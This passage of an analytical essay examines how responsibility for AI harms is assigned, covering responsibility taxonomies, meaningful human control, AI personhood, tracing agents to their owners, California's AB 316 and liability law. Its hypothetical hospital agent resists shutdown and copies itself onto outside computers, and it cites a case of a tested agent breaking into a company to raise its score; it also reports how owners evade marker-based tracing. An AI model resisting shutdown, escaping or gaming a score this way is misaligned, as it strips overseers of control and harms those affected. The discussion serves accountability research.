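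Their own view is that Matthias described only one of four gaps:

- **Culpability:** nobody can fairly take the blame for a harm.
- **Moral accountability:** people can't explain their own decisions to one another, as when a doctor can't tell a patient the reasons for an AI-assisted diagnosis.
- **Public accountability:** officials can't explain a decision to citizens because it came from a private contractor's software.
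- **Active responsibility:** engineers, managers and users don't recognize their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to carry it out.

Large bureaucracies produced all of these gaps long before AI, through the problem of many hands. Making AI systems easier to explain would help but wouldn't be enough, because investigators might understand a system's behaviour only after the damage was done.

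Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose to close the gaps through "meaningful human control", which has two conditions. *Tracking* requires the whole arrangement of people, rules and machines to respond to the reasons of the relevant people. The hospital agent fails this condition because the administrators' good reason to shut it down made no difference to what it did. *Tracing* requires that for every relevant action, at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands its abilities and limits, knows that they may have to answer for what it does, and can carry out that role. The hospital company might have met this condition by putting an engineer who understood the shutdown problem in charge of releases, with the power to stop them.

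This approach shifts attention from the machine's action to the earlier decision to use it. A military commander who knowingly sends out an unpredictable weapon can be to blame for the civilians it kills, even if he could not predict whom it would hit. The approach can also assign blame to people a court may overlook. In the Uber case, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci assign some initial blame to Arizona's authorities, who allowed the tests on public roads to attract technology companies.

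The approach works only if someone builds human control into the system beforehand. If a company releases an agent that nobody understands, applying the tracing condition reveals the lack of understanding but doesn't fix it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also accept that systems able to reprogram themselves may be incompatible with meaningful human control. Avoiding the responsibility gap would then mean not using those systems, which Matthias thought most people would refuse to accept.

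### Hilbert's layers of intent

Hilbert makes a bolder claim in an October 2026 article in PNAS, a leading American science journal. He argues that a person always sets an AI system's objective and that human choices shape every later stage, including the output. He divides these choices into five layers.

| Layer | What people choose | Who chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Objective | What the system optimizes for | Investors and developers |
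| 1. Training | The data, the design and the feedback that shape its behaviour | Developers |
| 2. Deployment | The purpose, the audience, the standing instructions and the safeguards | The company that offers the system |
| 3. Use | The particular request | Users |
| 4. Duty of care | Whether to watch for harm and correct it | Users and operators |

The layers differ in how specifically each party intended the result, and Hilbert ties this to the culpability ladder. He extends his dice comparison by contrasting a die that can land only one way with a fair one. The maker of the fixed die knows what every roll will show, which corresponds to purpose. The maker of the fair die doesn't know, and is at most reckless or negligent if a result does harm, depending on what was foreseeable.

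Hilbert imagines that harm follows only when a die lands on the same number five times in a row. A clear warning might then shift responsibility from the maker to the person who keeps rolling. He puts the chance at 0.01%, which is about right for one number chosen in advance, but the chance for any number is about 0.08%.

A loaded die falls between his two cases. Suppose the maker weights it so that six comes up half the time and each other number a tenth of the time. The chance of five identical rolls becomes

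(1/2)⁵ + 5 × (1/10)⁵ ≈ 3.1%

which is about forty times higher, although the maker still hasn't chosen any particular roll. A company that rewards a chatbot for keeping people talking has done something similar. It didn't write the harmful sentence, but it made sentences of that kind more likely.

Courts can then ask three questions about each layer. In the hospital case, suppose a contractor installed the agent and gave it permission to open accounts on outside computers.

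1. **Attribution:** was the choice this party's own deliberate conduct, and how specific was the intention behind it? The company chose to penalize every interruption, and the contractor chose the permissions. Neither intended the agent to escape.
2. **Causation:** did the choice contribute to the harm, was that kind of harm foreseeable, and would a reasonable alternative have reduced the risk? The company could have exempted planned maintenance from the penalty. The contractor could have refused the permissions.
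3. **Apportionment:** what share should each party bear? If the damage came to $10 million and a court assigned 70% of the fault to the company and 30% to the contractor, they would owe $7 million and $3 million. If nobody can separate their contributions, the victims may be able to collect the whole sum from either one.

Hilbert applies the same reasoning to systems that do something nobody asked for. He cites a 2026 case in which an AI agent being tested with its safeguards switched off broke into an outside company to get a better score. He thinks that when a system does something unexpected to serve a goal a person set, that person is more responsible for setting it.

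He admits that victims would have trouble proving their case because they rarely have access to a model's inner workings. He would therefore have courts presume a defect when a system causes a foreseeable kind of harm, and leave the company to show that it took care. He also suggests compensation funds for some cases in which many parties contributed. His article discloses that he has given expert testimony in lawsuits over social media algorithms and AI, so he is not a neutral observer of the courts' progress.

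Hilbert and Matthias agree that people choose to build learning machines, but Matthias denies that this choice gives them enough control over what the machines later do to be responsible for it. Hilbert answers that makers control the odds of harm, and that this is enough for some degree of responsibility. Hilbert has the better argument here, because the law has long accepted that people can be held responsible for creating a foreseeable risk. But his claim that the chain of human choices never breaks adds little, since his argument depends mostly on whether the risk was foreseeable.

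### When AI builds AI

Hilbert says the chain would break only if a system could replace its own objective with goals that nobody could trace to human input. He states that no existing system can do this, but the works he cites for that claim date from 2014 to 2020, so they are poor evidence about the systems of 2026.

AI systems now do much of the work of building new AI systems. Matthias anticipated something like this in 2004, when he discussed programs that evolve other programs, putting a layer of machine-written code between programmers and their product. Hilbert considers a case where one model produces the reward signal that trains another. He thinks this lengthens the chain of responsibility but doesn't break it, because a person still gave the supervising model its task.

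Suppose the hospital company tells an AI system to build a better version of its agent. This takes a thousand decisions about training tasks, scoring rules and tests. People make fifty of them and the AI makes the rest, including the decision to use the scoring rule that penalizes maintenance. Hilbert is right that the process starts with a human instruction, but his attribution question depends on how specific the human intention was, and "build a better version" is hardly specific. The company's responsibility would rest almost entirely on its decision to delegate the work and on how well it checked the result. If it also left the checking to AI, its responsibility would rest almost entirely on the decision to delegate.

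Hilbert compares developers to parents, whose decisions shape a child who then acts independently. But the comparison also counts against him, because parents are not usually liable for what their adult children do, even though the upbringing is still one of the causes. Someone can therefore remain a cause of harm after their responsibility for it has faded to nothing. Unlike parents, though, AI companies can often keep the power to retrain or stop what they have made. While they have that power, they have good reason to keep taking responsibility for the system.

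A counterexample to Hilbert's claim would also be hard to find, because he says that a system with wholly independent goals would no longer be machine learning as people know it. That makes the claim true almost by definition. It is safe as a statement about causes, but it doesn't show that someone could reasonably have foreseen each harm, which Matthias's argument calls into question.

### Holding the agent itself answerable

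*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) starts from a case in which tracing the human choices might not help. Someone sets up an AI agent that earns enough money to pay for its own servers. The owner dies and the agent keeps running. Years later it does harm, and there is nobody to sue. The same problem arises if the owner hides behind anonymous shell companies, or if volunteers around the world wrote the software.

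They propose making some agents legal persons in a limited sense. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can separate, as it already does for corporations. An agent could then be subject to penalties without having a vote or anyone believing that it is conscious. It would need a stable identity, perhaps through an official register or a cryptographic address, so that a court could find it.

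They take their model from maritime law, under which the authorities can arrest a ship and a claimant can sue it. Shipowners are often far away and hard to bring to court. If they don't appear to defend the ship, the court can have it sold to pay the claim. Similarly, a court could seize an agent's money or "arrest" its core software.

Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, consider the simpler rule that every agent must have a human or corporate owner. They think it would fail because some agents would still have no identifiable owner, and because an owner who did appear in court might escape liability by arguing that they neither controlled nor foresaw the agent's decision.

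The main objection is that personhood could shield the people who profit from the agent. If an agent with $50,000 in its account causes $5 million of damage and it alone is liable, its victims recover 1% of their losses, and its makers have an incentive to keep the account nearly empty. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci raise the related concern that legal personhood would draw attention away from human blame and from the duty to prevent harm. Hilbert considers personhood unnecessary.

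The objection defeats any version of personhood in which the agent's liability *replaces* its owner's. It is weaker if the agent's liability is additional, so that victims can take the agent's money and still pursue any person they can find. Ships are also an imperfect comparison, because a ship is valuable and can be in only one port at a time, while an agent can copy itself or move its money before a court acts. Seizing one copy of the software may accomplish nothing. Personhood therefore looks most useful for an agent with substantial assets that it can't easily move, and least useful for the hospital agent.

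### Tracing an agent to its owner

Many agents that seem to have no owner do have one, and the victim simply can't find out who it is. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, developed a method for tracing them. It relies on the fact that many capable agents run on a model hosted by a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The victim sees what the agent does but not which account is behind it. The hosting company has records of every account but doesn't know which one belongs to the agent in question. The method connects the two:

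1. An authorized investigator, such as the police or a website's abuse team, places a secret marker in something the agent will read.
2. The agent passes the text to its model, and the hosting company's logs record it under the owner's account.
3. The investigator gives the hosting company the marker and a narrow time window.
4. The company searches its logs for that window and lists the accounts that match.

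The simplest marker is an unusual string of characters, such as a made-up reference number. This works well if the owner isn't trying to hide. In the experiments, exact searches found every string planted in a conversation or a server's response, as long as nothing had altered the text before it reached the model. An owner who wants to hide can have another program reword everything the agent reads, which destroys the string.

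Chocron and colleagues therefore also use markers based on meaning or style. For conversations, they listed 30 possible writing traits. An investigator secretly picks five, which can be done in 142,506 ways, and works them into the messages. The company then looks for sessions that contain enough of the five. The table gives the results when the company required four matching traits for web pages and hacking exercises and three for conversations.

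| What the agent reads | Traced, no evasion | Traced after general rewording | Traced after targeted rewriting | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

In targeted rewriting, the owner knows the full list of possible traits, but not which five are in use, and removes any that appear. This defeated the method in most conversations. When nine traits were used instead of five, 84.7% of conversations remained traceable under that test's matching rule. Targeted rewriting also damaged the messages, which became about twice as long and lost more than a quarter of their names and numbers. An owner could instead discard every conversation that contained too many of the traits, but in one test this also discarded 84% of ordinary conversations.

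Even a false-match rate of 1.5% would produce about 150 false matches alongside the correct one if 10,000 conversations took place during the time window. The same number of web sessions would produce more than a thousand. Using nine traits and requiring six to match lowers the false-match rate for conversations to 0.2%, or about 20 in 10,000, but the method then finds only 79% of the marked conversations. Chocron and colleagues therefore describe the result as a ranked list for people to investigate, and they want a review before anyone acts on it.

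The tests used synthetic conversations, stored web pages and purpose-built hacking exercises, not agents operating in the real world. The method can't trace an agent that runs on its owner's computers, and it depends on the hosting company's honest cooperation. It also identifies only an account, which a criminal may have opened under a false name. Even so, it weakens the case for personhood in one respect. If an agent keeps running after its owner is gone but still depends on a hosted model, the hosting company can identify the account and cut it off without anyone putting the agent on trial.

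### California's AB 316

The owner or developer of an AI may try to blame the machine once victims have found them. For example, Air Canada's website chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay him about C$812.

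Under California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not defend a lawsuit by asserting that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule therefore covers developers, deployers and users. The state legislature passed it as AB 316 in 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. In *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, pointed to cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide.

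The ban was a precaution, as California's Office of Senate Floor Analyses, in *AB 316* (2025), knew of no defendant who had won with this defence. It also quoted a legal scholar's warning that personhood for AI might let the people who profit from it avoid liability. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that courts would read the bill as excluding all evidence about how an AI system behaved. Lawmakers amended the bill in September 2025 to make clear that defendants keep their other defences, including evidence that they did not cause the harm, that it was unforeseeable, or that somebody else was at fault.

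Those exceptions leave much of Matthias's problem in place. An analysis for the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *AB 316* (2025), warned that courts may struggle to apply rules based on foreseeability and blame to systems whose behaviour their makers can't foresee. AB 316 doesn't change those rules. It stops defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm on its own, but they can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what it would do, which is the part of the excuse that Matthias took seriously.

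In a California lawsuit over the hospital agent, the company could not argue that the agent had acted on its own. It could still blame the contractor for the permissions, and it could argue that nobody would have expected network software to copy itself elsewhere. That last argument would probably fail if the company's tests had shown the agent resisting shutdown, as in the Type 4 version. In the Type 3 version it might succeed, and the hospitals would have to seek compensation from the contractor or bear the loss.

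## What does sorting by responsibility show, and what does it hide?

The same behaviour by the hospital agent could fall under any of four types, and harms with nothing technical in common can share a type. Whether that is a strength depends on what the classification is for. Critch and Russell's test is whether a classification reveals new risks or suggests helpful interventions, and the tree does better on interventions.

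### Did the tree reveal anything new?

Most research papers on large-scale AI risk in 2023 were about a single advanced system that pursues the wrong goal. Someone who starts from that picture will look for danger inside one machine, but the tree's first branch covers harms that arise from interactions between machines, even when none of them is faulty.

But researchers already knew about such harms. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had described structural risks in 2019, Critch and Krueger had included uncoordinated development in their 2020 tree, and Critch had published the Production Web in 2021. Critch and Russell also credit their taxonomy with highlighting deliberate misuse, which had long been a standard category. Their taxonomy made known risks more prominent, which is a smaller achievement than discovering them.

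The prominence may still have been useful. Only five (7%) of the 74 documents behind Slattery and colleagues' AI Risk Repository covered multi-agent risks, meaning harm from the interaction of several AI systems, and all five date from 2024 or 2025.

The figure is probably too low. Multi-agent risk doesn't appear in any of the three drafts of the classification that Slattery and colleagues describe, so they seem to have added it later. All five documents are among the last 14 on their list, which suggests they didn't go back and check the earlier ones. Critch and Russell's paper is first on the list and isn't among the five, even though it discusses both the flash crash and the Production Web.

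### One mechanism, four remedies

Many of the harms in Critch and Russell's stories come from a flawed proxy, such as measuring benefit by frequent use. Flawed proxies can cause harms of each of the first four types. The Type 2 example below is invented, and the others adapt Critch and Russell's stories.

| Type | The flawed proxy | Why nobody corrects it | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Employers treat a predicted arrest as a sign of dishonesty | No single employer or police force can break the loop | Rules that bind all of them, and a body that watches the combined effect |
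| 2 | A hobbyist's app learns from clicks and unexpectedly attracts millions of users | The maker planned for a few friends | A limit on the number of copies until larger trials are complete |
| 3 | The email helper counts every draft a user sends as a success | The company believes that use means benefit | A separate measure of how users feel |
| 4 | X-corp keeps whatever attracts more users | The managers profit and would rather not know | Outside audits and a duty to record effects on well-being |

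An engineer would suggest much the same repair in every row, replacing the proxy with something closer to what people want. The cases differ in who would have to make the repair and why they haven't done so. The email company would probably be glad to survey its users once someone suggested it. X-corp could have run such a survey at any time, so telling its managers about a better measure would achieve little unless someone also forced them to use it. An employer that stopped using the arrest predictions would help its own applicants, but the police and other employers would keep the loop going.

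The table stops at Type 4 because criminals and hostile states that train a system to do harm choose a proxy that matches their goal, so no improvement in measurement would help their victims.

The best case for sorting by responsibility is that it helps a policymaker decide whether the people in charge need information, pressure or a police investigation. The mechanism of a harm only indicates what needs fixing.

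### One type, several mechanisms

The opposite problem appears in Type 2, which contains both the leaked hate speech and the chatbot that advised friends to drop out together. The company could have guarded against the leak with ordinary information security, by restricting access to the test material and deleting it after use. Making an AI system sensitive to the number of copies in use would not have prevented the theft of a text file. That measure might have helped with the chatbot, which its makers published on purpose and had no need to keep secret.

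Type 1 is even more varied. A five-second pause was enough to interrupt the flash crash. Pausing hiring would not help the people the arrest-prediction program had shut out of work, because the program would still hold the same records when hiring resumed. Its users would have to stop feeding it the results of its own predictions, for instance by leaving out arrests it had prompted. In the Production Web, the companies can't be safely stopped, so any remedy has to come before people depend on them.

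When discussing technical remedies, Critch and Russell also sort problems by the number of people and AI systems involved. In "single/single delegation", one person relies on one system, which might deceive that person to win approval. In "multi/single delegation", several people share a system, such as an office assistant, and want different things from it. In "multi/multi delegation", many systems serve many people and may undo one another's work, even though everyone would do better if the systems cooperated.

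Each of these categories can include harms from more than one of the six types. The flash crash involved many systems serving many people, and so would a war between two states' fleets of drones. Critch and Russell also suggest that regulators could classify algorithms with something like UML, a standard diagram language that software engineers use to show how a system's parts work together and where people come in. A regulator could use such diagrams to spot a dangerous feedback loop without knowing what anyone intended. So although Critch and Russell's tree sorts harms by accountability, they don't rely on accountability alone to explain how to build something safely.

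### How can a complete scheme cover so little?

Slattery and colleagues sort risks by the kind of harm or hazard into 24 subdomains, such as privacy, fraud and environmental damage. The average document in their collection touches eight, and the broadest touches 20. Critch and Russell's paper touches four:

- cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm
- competitive dynamics
- governance failure
- lack of capability or robustness

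The tree can sort any harm that someone has already thought of, but it doesn't help people think of harms. Suppose a popular chatbot leaked the medical records of ten million people. The tree would have a place for the case, probably Type 3. But working through its five questions in advance wouldn't prompt anyone to think of medical records, because none of the questions mentions privacy or any other particular harm. Developers can use a list of 24 subdomains as a reminder of harms to check for.

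The paper also scores lower because Slattery and colleagues filed each risk under only the subdomain that fitted it best. Critch and Russell's description of Type 4 includes pollution and misinformation. The repository has a separate subdomain for each, but Slattery and colleagues filed the whole description under competitive dynamics. They filed the lab leaks and addictive products of Type 2 under lack of capability or robustness, although an addictive product is arguably too capable. A more generous count would raise the score, but the paper would still omit many familiar harms.

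The repository also provides evidence for sorting by responsibility. Slattery and colleagues labelled 1,480 of their 1,725 risks by cause, following the original wording as closely as they could. The results describe how people write about AI risk, but don't measure how often each kind of harm happens.

| Label | Result |
|---|---|
| Who or what causes the risk | AI 42%, human 38%, other or unclear 20% |
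| Intent | Intentional 35%, unintentional 35%, other or unclear 30% |
| Timing | Before deployment 13%, after deployment 62%, other or unclear 25% |

In the largest group of risks, an AI system is listed as the cause. This is true of 87% of the risks involving false or misleading information, while a human is listed as the cause of only 4%. A reader of these documents would learn that chatbots make things up, but not that a company decided to release them, so anyone who uses the tree has to look for the people involved.

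The combinations of labels reveal more than the totals. Humans intentionally cause about 23% of all the risks and unintentionally cause only about 9%. For AI systems the pattern is reversed, with about 20% unintentional and less than 10% intentional. The literature therefore covers malicious people and malfunctioning AI systems much more than careless people, to whom the tree gives Types 2 and 3. The 9% probably leaves out some of the people in Type 4, because the repository counts expected side effects as intentional. Even so, the tree gives unusual weight to carelessness, which most other schemes cover only briefly.

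### Do people agree on the answers?

A classification isn't much use for keeping records if two people classify the same case differently. Nobody seems to have tested whether people using the Critch-Russell tree agree. The repository is the nearest large-scale comparison, and its team hasn't formally tested whether outsiders can use it consistently. A single reviewer coded each risk and discussed it with the team when that seemed necessary.

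Their account of the early drafts suggests such a test would be worthwhile. The coders had trouble deciding how much the word "cause" covered, because intent and timing also seemed to be part of it. They replaced it with "actor", then changed that to "entity" after an expert objected that a tool isn't an actor. They also found their first definitions of intent too vague and rewrote them.

Even the final definitions don't specify whose intent matters. Among risks in which an AI system pursues goals that conflict with human ones, 52% count as intentional, almost always because the AI caused the result by pursuing its own goal. The tree would usually put the same events in Type 2 or 3, since the makers did not intend them. A policymaker comparing the two schemes could easily mistake this difference for a disagreement about the facts.

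Descriptions of power concentration, in which a few companies or governments gain control through AI, present it as intentional in 35% of cases, unintentional in 33%, and unclear or mixed in 31%. The writers may disagree about one process, or they may have different processes in mind. A government that uses AI to silence its critics intends to gain power, while customers who all choose the best product may create a monopoly without meaning to. The figures show that "power concentration" is too broad a label to have one type, but not that coders would disagree about a particular case.

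Studies of AI incidents give more direct evidence about how well coders agree. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 reported incidents in which AI harmed children or could have. Two researchers coded the incidents independently, and the team measured their agreement on a random 150 before they discussed their differences. On Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to Cohen's kappa, their agreement was 0.73 for the kind of harm and 0.67 for what had gone wrong. By convention, scores between 0.67 and 0.80 support only tentative conclusions, and firm conclusions require a score above 0.80.

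Agreement was lowest at two boundaries, one of which was between improper and malicious use. That distinction depends mainly on state of mind, and it resembles the line between the tree's first four types and its last two. Jiao and colleagues don't give a separate agreement score for this boundary, and no study here measured agreement on intent alone.

Technical causes seem easier to label consistently. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), engineers sorted failures of an AI service into four root causes, such as faulty infrastructure or a badly configured model. When they relabelled 31 of the incidents, the new labels matched the old with a kappa of 0.89. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the sample was small and a service failure is much simpler than a harm to a child. But engineers can also inspect the system that failed, whereas someone coding from a newspaper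 can't check what a manager was thinking. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), three of the developers of a scheme for AI security incidents tried it on just five cases, and their agreement scores were between 0.65 and 0.78. Agreement between humans and a language model was lower, at around 0.55, so using AI to label the cases would not have solved the problem at the time.

High raw agreement can also be misleading when a category is rare. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) covers how organizations respond to AI incidents. Two people decided whether each of 300 records involved new protections against conflicts of interest, and they agreed on 291, or 97%. But nearly all of those were records that both had left unmarked. Given how seldom each person used the label, chance alone would have produced 96.4% agreement, so the corrected score is

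κ = (0.970 − 0.964) / (1 − 0.964) ≈ 0.17

They both applied the conflict-of-interest label to only one record. The score was 0.91 for interventions by courts and the police, which are common and leave a public trace. Coders looking for state weaponization in a general collection of incidents might have the same trouble as with conflicts of interest, because few reports would contain it and governments would hide the evidence.

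The tree's structure adds a difficulty of its own, because a mistake at any question sends the case to the wrong type. Suppose two coders have a 90% chance of agreeing at each question, whatever happened at the others. They would both put a simple Type 1 case in the same place 90% of the time. A Type 6 case requires five answers, so the chance falls to

0.9⁵ ≈ 59%

The tree is likely to give the least consistent results for the most serious accusations. Coders also can't answer "unknown", although evidence of what a maker expected often comes out only in court, years later. An investigator using the tree would benefit from adding an option like the repository's "other".

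### Does blame make technology more dangerous?

Safety engineers raise the more basic objection that looking for someone to blame gets in the way of preventing the next accident. They often cite a TWA flight to Washington that hit a mountain in Virginia in December 1974, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood an approach instruction. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

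The US aviation regulator responded by setting up a national system for reporting near misses. Pilots had reason to distrust the regulator, which could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which can't punish them, took over collecting the reports. NASA removes names before it shares what it has learned. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days normally escapes a penalty.

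European experience suggests that such promises matter. A 2001 Danish law gave air traffic controllers confidentiality and immunity, and their reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. The law also made reporting compulsory, so immunity can't explain the whole increase. In the Netherlands, controllers' reports reportedly fell by about half after prosecutors charged some of them over a near-collision at Amsterdam's airport.

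Another reason Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, calls blame "the enemy of safety" is that investigators tend to stop looking once they have found a culprit. She thinks accidents in complex systems usually come from the way the parts interact and from weak controls over the whole, so replacing one person or component leaves the danger in place. In the case of the Therac-25, a faulty radiation machine she studied, the manufacturer blamed a switch for one overdose, redesigned the switch and announced a huge improvement in safety. The machine went on to injure and kill more patients. Earlier models had hardware that physically prevented an overdose, but the company had left it out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead.

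According to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), aviation explicitly inspired the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports meant to help companies learn from one another's mistakes. But the database relies on news stories and public submissions. Developers hold the full records of what their systems did, but they have "poor incentives" to share their findings, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025).

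A company that publishes figures on its chatbot's failures can look far more dangerous than one that never counts them. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched the database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024, representing two cases, and 12 entries for 2025, which they estimated to represent between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. One of the 2025 entries was based on OpenAI's own statement about its users.

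Mengesha and colleagues propose monitoring harm by comparing its growth with the growth in people's exposure to it. This doesn't require assigning blame or knowing what the makers intended. If the number of harmful conversations rose by 50% while the number of relevant conversations doubled, the harm per conversation would have fallen by a quarter. They would call that trend "mitigating", because safeguards may be working even though total harm is still rising. If harm grew faster than exposure, they would call the trend "escalating", and it would need an urgent response.

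They also warn that databases built from news reports favour sudden, dramatic events over slow and diffuse ones. Type 1 harms, which the tree's first branch covers, are often slow and diffuse, so a regulator who relied on these databases might miss them.

### Accountability that looks forward

Even the aviation example involves some sorting by responsibility. NASA's scheme does not protect people who commit deliberate violations or crimes, and the safety literature calls this approach a "just culture" to distinguish it from one with no blame at all. Such a system has to separate honest mistakes from reckless and deliberate acts, which requires the same kind of judgment about state of mind as the tree.

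Immunity also suits pilots better than some AI companies. A pilot would probably die in a crash and already wants to prevent one, so the main obstacle to safety is a lack of information. X-corp's managers make money from the harm they cause and don't suffer it themselves. Promising them immunity in return for a report would remove one of the few reasons they have to stop. Protection for people who report makes most sense in Types 2 and 3, where the makers would want to correct the problem. Even there, it would work best if it covered the information a company volunteered but not the underlying harm, so that victims could still sue.

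US aviation law partly separates preventing crashes from assigning fault. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes to prevent more of them, and people who sue for damages can't use its reports as evidence, so they have to prove fault by other means. AI has no comparable arrangement. Mengesha and colleagues note that companies must report serious incidents to different authorities under the EU's AI Act, but nobody is responsible for combining or publishing the reports. The reporting laws in California and New York cover only a handful of developers and the most serious events, and they don't require public disclosure either.

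Accountability can also mean having the job of preventing further harm, no matter who was at fault before. Jiao and colleagues sort their incidents partly this way, linking each family of failures to the people able to intervene.

| What went wrong | Incidents | Who can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| The way people deployed, designed or governed the product | 779 | Product makers, the institutions that use the product, and regulators |
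| Misuse | 297 | Platforms, through the controls they place on users |
| The model's behaviour | 196 | Developers |
| Handling of private data | 59 | Developers and deployers together |

The model was the main cause in only about 15% of the incidents. That share depends on the coders' judgment, which was only moderately consistent, and on what journalists chose to report. The data also lists only one main cause per incident, even when several things went wrong.

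In 2025 a weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. Jiao and colleagues count this as a failure of the model, but they also observe that the error was ordinary and that the harm became serious because nobody had to confirm the alarm before armed officers responded. The developer could reduce false alarms, and the school could have a person check each one. If the harm were widespread enough to count, the tree would consider only what the detector's makers expected, so it would leave out the school.

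Asking who should fix a problem doesn't replace asking who was to blame for it. A school that ignores an instruction to check alarms needs a reason to obey next time, usually a penalty. An investigation that never names anyone may also leave the victims without an explanation. But within days a regulator can ask who should fix a problem, long before a court can determine what anyone knew.

### Schemes that combine both approaches

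Several later taxonomies include responsibility as one element among others. In *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) describe Critch and Russell's scheme as focusing on the relevant stakeholders rather than categories of risk. Their own taxonomy has 13 categories of large-scale risk, such as harm to democracy or the economy, and 50 sources of those risks. One source is unclear responsibility. On this view, harm can happen partly because nobody has to answer for it. Critch and Russell suggest something similar about Type 1, but their tree uses missing accountability only to sort harm that has already happened.

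Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, sort risks by "causal responsibility" into misuse by people, misalignment of AI systems, and systemic risks that emerge when AI becomes part of society. They rate severity separately, from harm to individuals up to threats to humanity's future. They also list "amplifiers" that can make any of these risks worse, including races between developers, accidents, and companies' indifference.

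Treating indifference as an amplifier rather than a type has an advantage, because indifference can contribute to several types of harm. A company that ignores warnings could make its product easier for criminals to misuse, fail to correct a misaligned system, or add to a harm that many firms cause together. In Critch and Russell's tree, a careless firm among two hundred others falls under Type 1, which hides its carelessness. Critch and Russell acknowledge that unconcerned creators make all the earlier types of harm more likely, but their diagram cannot show this. Grey and Segerie's scheme also hides some responsibility. It assigns primary responsibility for misalignment to the AI system itself, so readers can overlook the people who chose its training and released it unless they also check the list of amplifiers.

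Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, goes further and gives each risk seven separate labels:

- **Intent:** intentional or unintentional.
- **Competency:** the AI succeeds at something people don't want, or fails at something they do.
- **Entity:** humans, AI, or both.
- **Polarity:** one agent, or several that interact.
- **Linearity:** a simple chain of causes, or feedback loops and cascades.
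- **Reach:** the harm stays mostly with those involved, or spills over to others.
- **Order:** a direct effect, or a consequence of an earlier one.

Many of the labels come with suggested measures. For intentional harm, Chin suggests that companies check who their customers are. For risks with several agents, the suggestions include mapping how the agents interact. For cascades, Chin recommends Leveson's method of analysis. The flash crash would qualify both as a risk with several agents and as a cascade, but the tree shows only that no unified group was in charge.

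Chin then traces how each of six catastrophic risks could unfold, from hazard to event to harm. For biological weapons, the hazard is a model with dangerous knowledge, the event is the release of a pathogen, and the harm is mass injury and death. Each step is a place to intervene, as in an engineer's fault tree.

The labels allow 192 combinations (2⁶ × 3), compared with the tree's six types, and they are no easier to apply. For example, Chin labels the reach of chemical, biological and nuclear risks "internalized", meaning that the harm falls mostly on those directly involved, but a released pathogen would mainly kill people who had no part in making it.

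Chin's scheme also has only two values for intent, so the managers who ignored warnings at X-corp have no clear place in it. Replacing the two values with the law's four grades of fault, plus one for no fault, would fix this and raise the number of combinations to 480. But coders would have to distinguish recklessness from negligence, and they would usually be working from news reports that don't reveal who had seen a warning.

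## How far does liability law reach each type of harm?

A court is better placed than most investigators to answer the questions in the Critch-Russell tree, because it can demand a company's documents and question its managers under oath. But judges apply older rules about shared fault, carelessness, defective products and deliberate harm rather than the tree, and those rules fit some of the six types of harm much better than others.

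| Type | Closest legal rule | Where it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1, diffusion of responsibility | Joint and several liability, or a compensation fund | Perhaps no single firm was at fault |
| 2, bigger than expected | Negligence | A maker who reasonably expected few users may owe nothing |
| 3, worse than expected | Negligence and product liability | Victims must prove a fault in a system they can't inspect |
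| 4, willful indifference | Punitive damages | Victims need evidence of what managers knew |
| 5, criminal weaponization | Criminal law for the culprit, rules on intervening acts for the maker | The culprit is hard to catch, and the maker often isn't liable for someone else's crime |
| 6, state weaponization | Claims against the state | Immunity |

### Sharing the cost among many contributors

Suppose two companies cause $100,000 in harm, and the rich one bears 10% of the fault while the bankrupt one bears 90%. Under several liability, each owes only its own share, so the victim collects $10,000. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full $100,000 from the rich company, which then has to pursue the bankrupt one for its share. Some US states apply joint and several liability only to a defendant with more than half of the fault, so the victim there would again collect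 $10,000.

Joint and several liability would let a victim of the two hundred small chatbot firms sue one firm instead of all of them. But it only determines who pays among parties already liable, so the victim must still show that the firm was careless or sold a defective product, and that this contributed to the injury. If each firm's chatbot did little harm by itself, perhaps none of the firms was at fault.

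Victims may not know whose product hurt them. California's highest court faced that problem in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). About two hundred companies had made DES, a drug that caused cancer in some daughters of women who took it during pregnancy. Decades later, the daughters couldn't tell whose pills their mothers had taken. The court let them recover from each manufacturer according to its share of the market, so a company that had sold 5% of the pills owed 5% of the damages. This was reasonable because the pills were essentially identical. Chatbots differ from firm to firm, so a careful firm could fairly object to paying for harm caused by a careless competitor.

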